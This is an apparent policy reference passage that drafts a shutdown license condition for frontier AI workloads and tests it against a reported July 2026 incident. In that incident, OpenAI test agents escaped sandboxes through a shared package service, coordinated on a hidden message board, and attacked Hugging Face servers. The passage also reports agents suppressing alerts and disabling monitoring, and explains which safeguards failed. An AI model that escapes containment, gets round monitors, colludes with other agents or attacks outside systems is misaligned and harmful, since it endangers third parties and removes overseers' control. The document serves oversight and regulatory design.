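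A training run can also be split across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of, for example, 5,000 chips could work together on one large run. If the license covered a single building, the operator could truthfully report that the building had stopped while the run continued elsewhere. The shutdown duty should therefore cover every site used for the run, and the regulator would need readings from all of them for the same period.

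Finally, the more a check reveals about a model, the more it tends to expose the developer's secrets. A power meter reveals little, whereas re-running part of the model's training requires the code, the data and the weights. One solution is to run the check in a closed facility where the regulator controls the chips and the developer controls what information leaves, though each side would have to trust the other's security. Another is confidential computing, which lets a chip run a test on encrypted data and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing confidential material. Under a shutdown duty, such a test could show whether a model had exceeded a score that triggers a stop, but the regulator would still need to check separately that the facility was running the same model.

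## A model license condition tested on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

The short license condition below combines the rules worked out so far, so that they can be checked against a real event, the July 2026 Hugging Face attack. The condition is this reference's own illustration, and no regulator or company has adopted it.

### The condition

1. Scope. This condition applies to every workload in which a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can run code or use tools. It covers training, testing and internal use, at this facility and at any site linked to it.
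2. Limiting conditions. The workload must be able to reach only the network addresses and other workloads that the license lists. A monitoring system that the model cannot alter must examine the model's actions.
3. Required tests. Every 24 hours, the operator must try to break out of a sample workload, check the traffic of every shared service against the license's list, and give the monitoring system a known example of forbidden behavior. Every 31 days, it must show that it can halt all copies of one model.
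4. Triggers. The operator must stop the affected workloads if they do not meet a limiting condition (with 30 minutes allowed for a monitoring fault), if it fails or misses a required test, if a model enters an outside system or gains administrator access to an internal one without permission, or if a security alert suggests any of these. Discovery occurs as soon as any employee or company record notes the facts.
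5. Completion times. The operator must cut the workload's network access within 5 minutes of discovery and halt the workload within 30, or within 15 if a model is acting in an outside system. It may call off the halt only by showing within that time that the trigger did not occur. Nobody on shift may extend these times.
6. Safe state. The affected workloads have stopped, the models involved have no network access, and the operator has saved their weights and logs. If the operator cannot tell which workloads to stop, it must stop all those that share the same service. If it cannot confirm within an hour that they have stopped, it must power down their chips.
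7. Exceptions. Only a named official of the regulator may grant an exception, for up to 72 hours, with a written reason published the same day. The deadlines keep running while the official decides. No exception is available once a model has entered an outside system.
8. Notice and restart. The operator must telephone the regulator, and the owner of any system a model has entered, within an hour of discovery. It may restart after repairing the fault and passing the tests in clause 3. If a model gained access without permission, or if nobody has explained an alert, the operator must also send the regulator its evidence and wait 48 hours, during which the regulator may object.

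| Number | Reason |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | The EU AI Act uses this threshold, so large developers already have to keep count |
| 24 hours between tests | A fault that starts at a random time lasts 12 hours on average before the next test, and software can do most of the testing |
| 31 days between drills | This is the typical interval for testing a reactor's emergency generators |
| 30 minutes without monitoring | An earlier OpenAI model took about an hour to get out of its sandbox |
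| 5 minutes to disconnect | A person needs time to act if the automatic trip fails |
| 30 minutes to halt | OpenAI now gives its own staff this long to rule out a false alarm |
| 15 minutes if a model is acting outside | The harm has already begun, so the operator gets half the usual time |
| 1 hour to confirm the stop and telephone | The owner of the other system can change its passwords while they still matter |
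| 72 hours for an exception | The NRC gave Millstone this long to repair a fan |
| 48 hours before some restarts | The NRC allows itself two working days to answer a written request |

Like most completion times for reactors, these numbers are judgments.

The scope clause includes internal models because the model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe's rules may not cover that model. The requirement for a monitor the model cannot alter addresses another recent concern. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

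### The attack

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted tests called ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

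METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them, because they expected a check for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

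The dates and times below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, with times in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet, and an internal team notices |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| July 4–6 | Agent traffic brings down the package service. Staff find that agents have had administrator access, and rebuild the service |
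| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11, 4:38 a.m. | Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| July 11, 4:07 p.m. | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19, 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
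| July 19, 5:37 p.m. | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

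By July 13 the attack was already fading. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about 1:30 a.m. on July 12. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs.

#### Which safeguards failed

OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the package service did, and agents got out through previously unknown flaws in it. The service also broke the isolation between agents.

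OpenAI's system for monitoring what models think and do did not cover these runs. The company claims that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it, and METR's remit did not include the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI has also used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring methods.

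OpenAI's ordinary security alerts worked on June 27, July 5 and July 19. On June 27, staff knew roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know of the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using one in late May.

### When the clock would have started

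OpenAI counts as the operator in this exercise because it controlled the workloads. Neither OpenAI nor METR states how much computing went into the research model, but OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model would very probably fall within clause 1.

| Reported fact | What starts the clock | Compared with the first breach on July 11 | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
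| A team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May | Lost isolation | More than six weeks before | The exact date, and what the team did next |
| Staff trace the June 27 alert to agents using the package service as a message board | Lost isolation | Two weeks before | Whether staff knew that agents had reached the internet |
| Staff find on July 5 that agents had administrator access | Unauthorized access to an internal system | Five days before | Whether a regulator would have accepted the repair |
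| New runs begin on July 7 without monitoring of the models' actions | Lost monitoring | Three days before | Whether OpenAI could have argued that its other security tools counted |
| Agents reach the internet on July 8 | Daily traffic check, by July 9 | Two days before | Whether the service's records would have shown it in time |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert on July 19 | Security alert | Eight days after | Whether staff could have told which runs to stop |
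| OpenAI links its agents to the attack on July 20 | Known entry to an outside system | Nine days after | Nothing important |

A license with only the last trigger would have been useless here, because its time limit would have started at discovery on July 20, a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out and a day after OpenAI began stopping them.

Applied to the July 19 alert, the license condition would have helped OpenAI but not Hugging Face. The operator would have had to cut network access by 12:08 p.m. and halt the runs by 12:33. OpenAI began to stop them five hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, and took control of one of the machines hosting the package service. Staff connected the alert with ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might have had to stop everything that used the package service.

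#### The June 27 alert

The June alert is the strongest case for a lost-safeguard trigger. Staff had identified the run and knew that its agents were using the package service to communicate and to move through the network. Because the license did not list that channel, clause 4 would have required a stop even though staff apparently thought the behavior was not serious.

Halting training in late May until OpenAI had restored the isolation might have changed how the model behaved in July, as well as removed the model's way out. The agents that built the second message board had trained while the first one existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behavior behind the attack.

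#### What a daily test would have found

A tester attempting the breakout in clause 3 might well have missed the flaw that agents exploited, and would then have recorded a pass. Nobody had known about the flaw, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6 before agents later succeeded.

The traffic check covers only whether the service has contacted an unlisted address or carried data between workloads, so it works even if nobody has found the flaw. The agents' first known outside connection after the rebuild was at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, so a daily check would have covered it by 12:06 a.m. on July 9, over two days before the breach. The messages would also have been hard to miss, since METR counted 1,188 of them in the first three hours after the main board's first message.

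This assumes that the service kept usable records and that a person or program compared them with the list. OpenAI later reconstructed many connections to the minute, so some records existed, but they may not have been complete or easy to search at the time.

#### The restart after July 5

The restart rule looks weaker. OpenAI had found unauthorized administrator access, blocked the route that agents had used, and rebuilt the service within hours. Clause 8 would have required it to send this evidence to the regulator and wait 48 hours, so the tests would have resumed on about July 8 instead of July 7. The regulator might have accepted the repair if it knew only about the access, but with the June 27 finding as well, it would probably have asked how the agents had been communicating. This is a good reason for clause 8 to require the operator to submit earlier alerts for the same system.

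The monitoring requirement would have been harder to satisfy. Even with the package service repaired, OpenAI could not have restarted these runs until it had extended monitoring to them.

### What OpenAI did instead

OpenAI eventually stopped more than the model license condition requires, but much more slowly. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 and removed the package service from the research environment. By July 23 it reported that all workloads using the research model's family had shut down. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it. Staff then found another version from the same family still running and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

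A 30-minute deadline would therefore have been unrealistic for OpenAI in July. The company is now developing a tool that can find and halt tests by model, task or type of workload. Under the monthly drill in clause 3, operators would need to have such a tool before an emergency. An operator that could not halt every copy of a model in the drill would have to stop the affected work until it could.

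The condition would also have changed what a government had to prove. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The state has to persuade a court that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance or an unfair business practice, and no court has ruled on either claim. Under the model condition, a regulator would only have to show that staff identified the unlisted channel in June and that the run was still going more than 30 minutes later.

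### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose an engineer tests a network connection without recording the test. The monitoring system raises an alert, nobody can explain it within 30 minutes, and the operator cannot tell which workload is responsible. All 100,000 chips share the service, so the operator stops them all and then waits 48 hours under clause 8.

chip-hours lost = 100,000 × 48 = 4.8 million

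cost = 4.8 million × hourly rental price of one chip

Every dollar in the hourly price per chip therefore adds $4.8 million to the cost of the stop. The stop lengthens a 29-day training run by about 7 percent. An abrupt halt could also waste up to an hour of work since the last checkpoint, or another 100,000 chip-hours.

One such stop is probably tolerable for a company that can afford 100,000 chips, but frequent stops would not be. If the daily tests gave a false failure on 1 percent of days, and each false failure caused a full 48-hour stop, the facility would lose about 17.5 million chip-hours a year, or 2 percent of its capacity.

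True alarms could lead to more lost computing time than false ones. OpenAI told the state about roughly 80 losses of control, all of which happened during testing, according to California's complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Eighty full stops of 48 hours would add up to 160 days. Many of those incidents may have been minor or may have overlapped, so this is not an estimate of the time OpenAI would have lost under the condition. Stopping only an affected workload of 2,000 chips would lose 96,000 chip-hours, one-fiftieth of the loss from a full stop.

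An operator can also avoid most of the delay by keeping good records. If the engineer had logged the network test, staff could have explained the alert within minutes and called off the halt.

### Written with the answer known

The condition does well against this attack partly because it was written afterward. A drafter who has read about the message board would think to restrict communication between workloads and check the traffic of shared services. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, so a drafter in early 2026 might have included neither requirement.

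To see roughly how much this matters, suppose the license had left out the clauses that most clearly depend on hindsight and required only that workloads have no internet access and that somebody monitor the models' actions. Both are ordinary precautions, and OpenAI already intended the first. The June 27 alert might then not have stopped the run, because staff could have treated the message board as an internal matter. But the forbidden internet access in late May would still have triggered the license's deadline, and the unmonitored July runs would have breached the license from the start. This still supports a lost-safeguard trigger, but it leaves a much weaker case for the exact tests and deadlines.

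The exercise also cannot show that OpenAI's staff would have obeyed the condition. They might have argued in June that a message board inside the company's own systems did not count as a loss of isolation. Even a prompt stop might only have delayed the attack, since agents found a new way out within two days of the July repair.

A fairer test would settle the condition's wording now and apply it to incidents the drafter has not studied. The 80 or so cases OpenAI reported to California would be a good start, if the company or the court released the dates of each alert, stop and restart. An evaluator would also need a sample of days on which nothing went wrong, because incident reports cannot show how often the condition would stop a facility for no reason.
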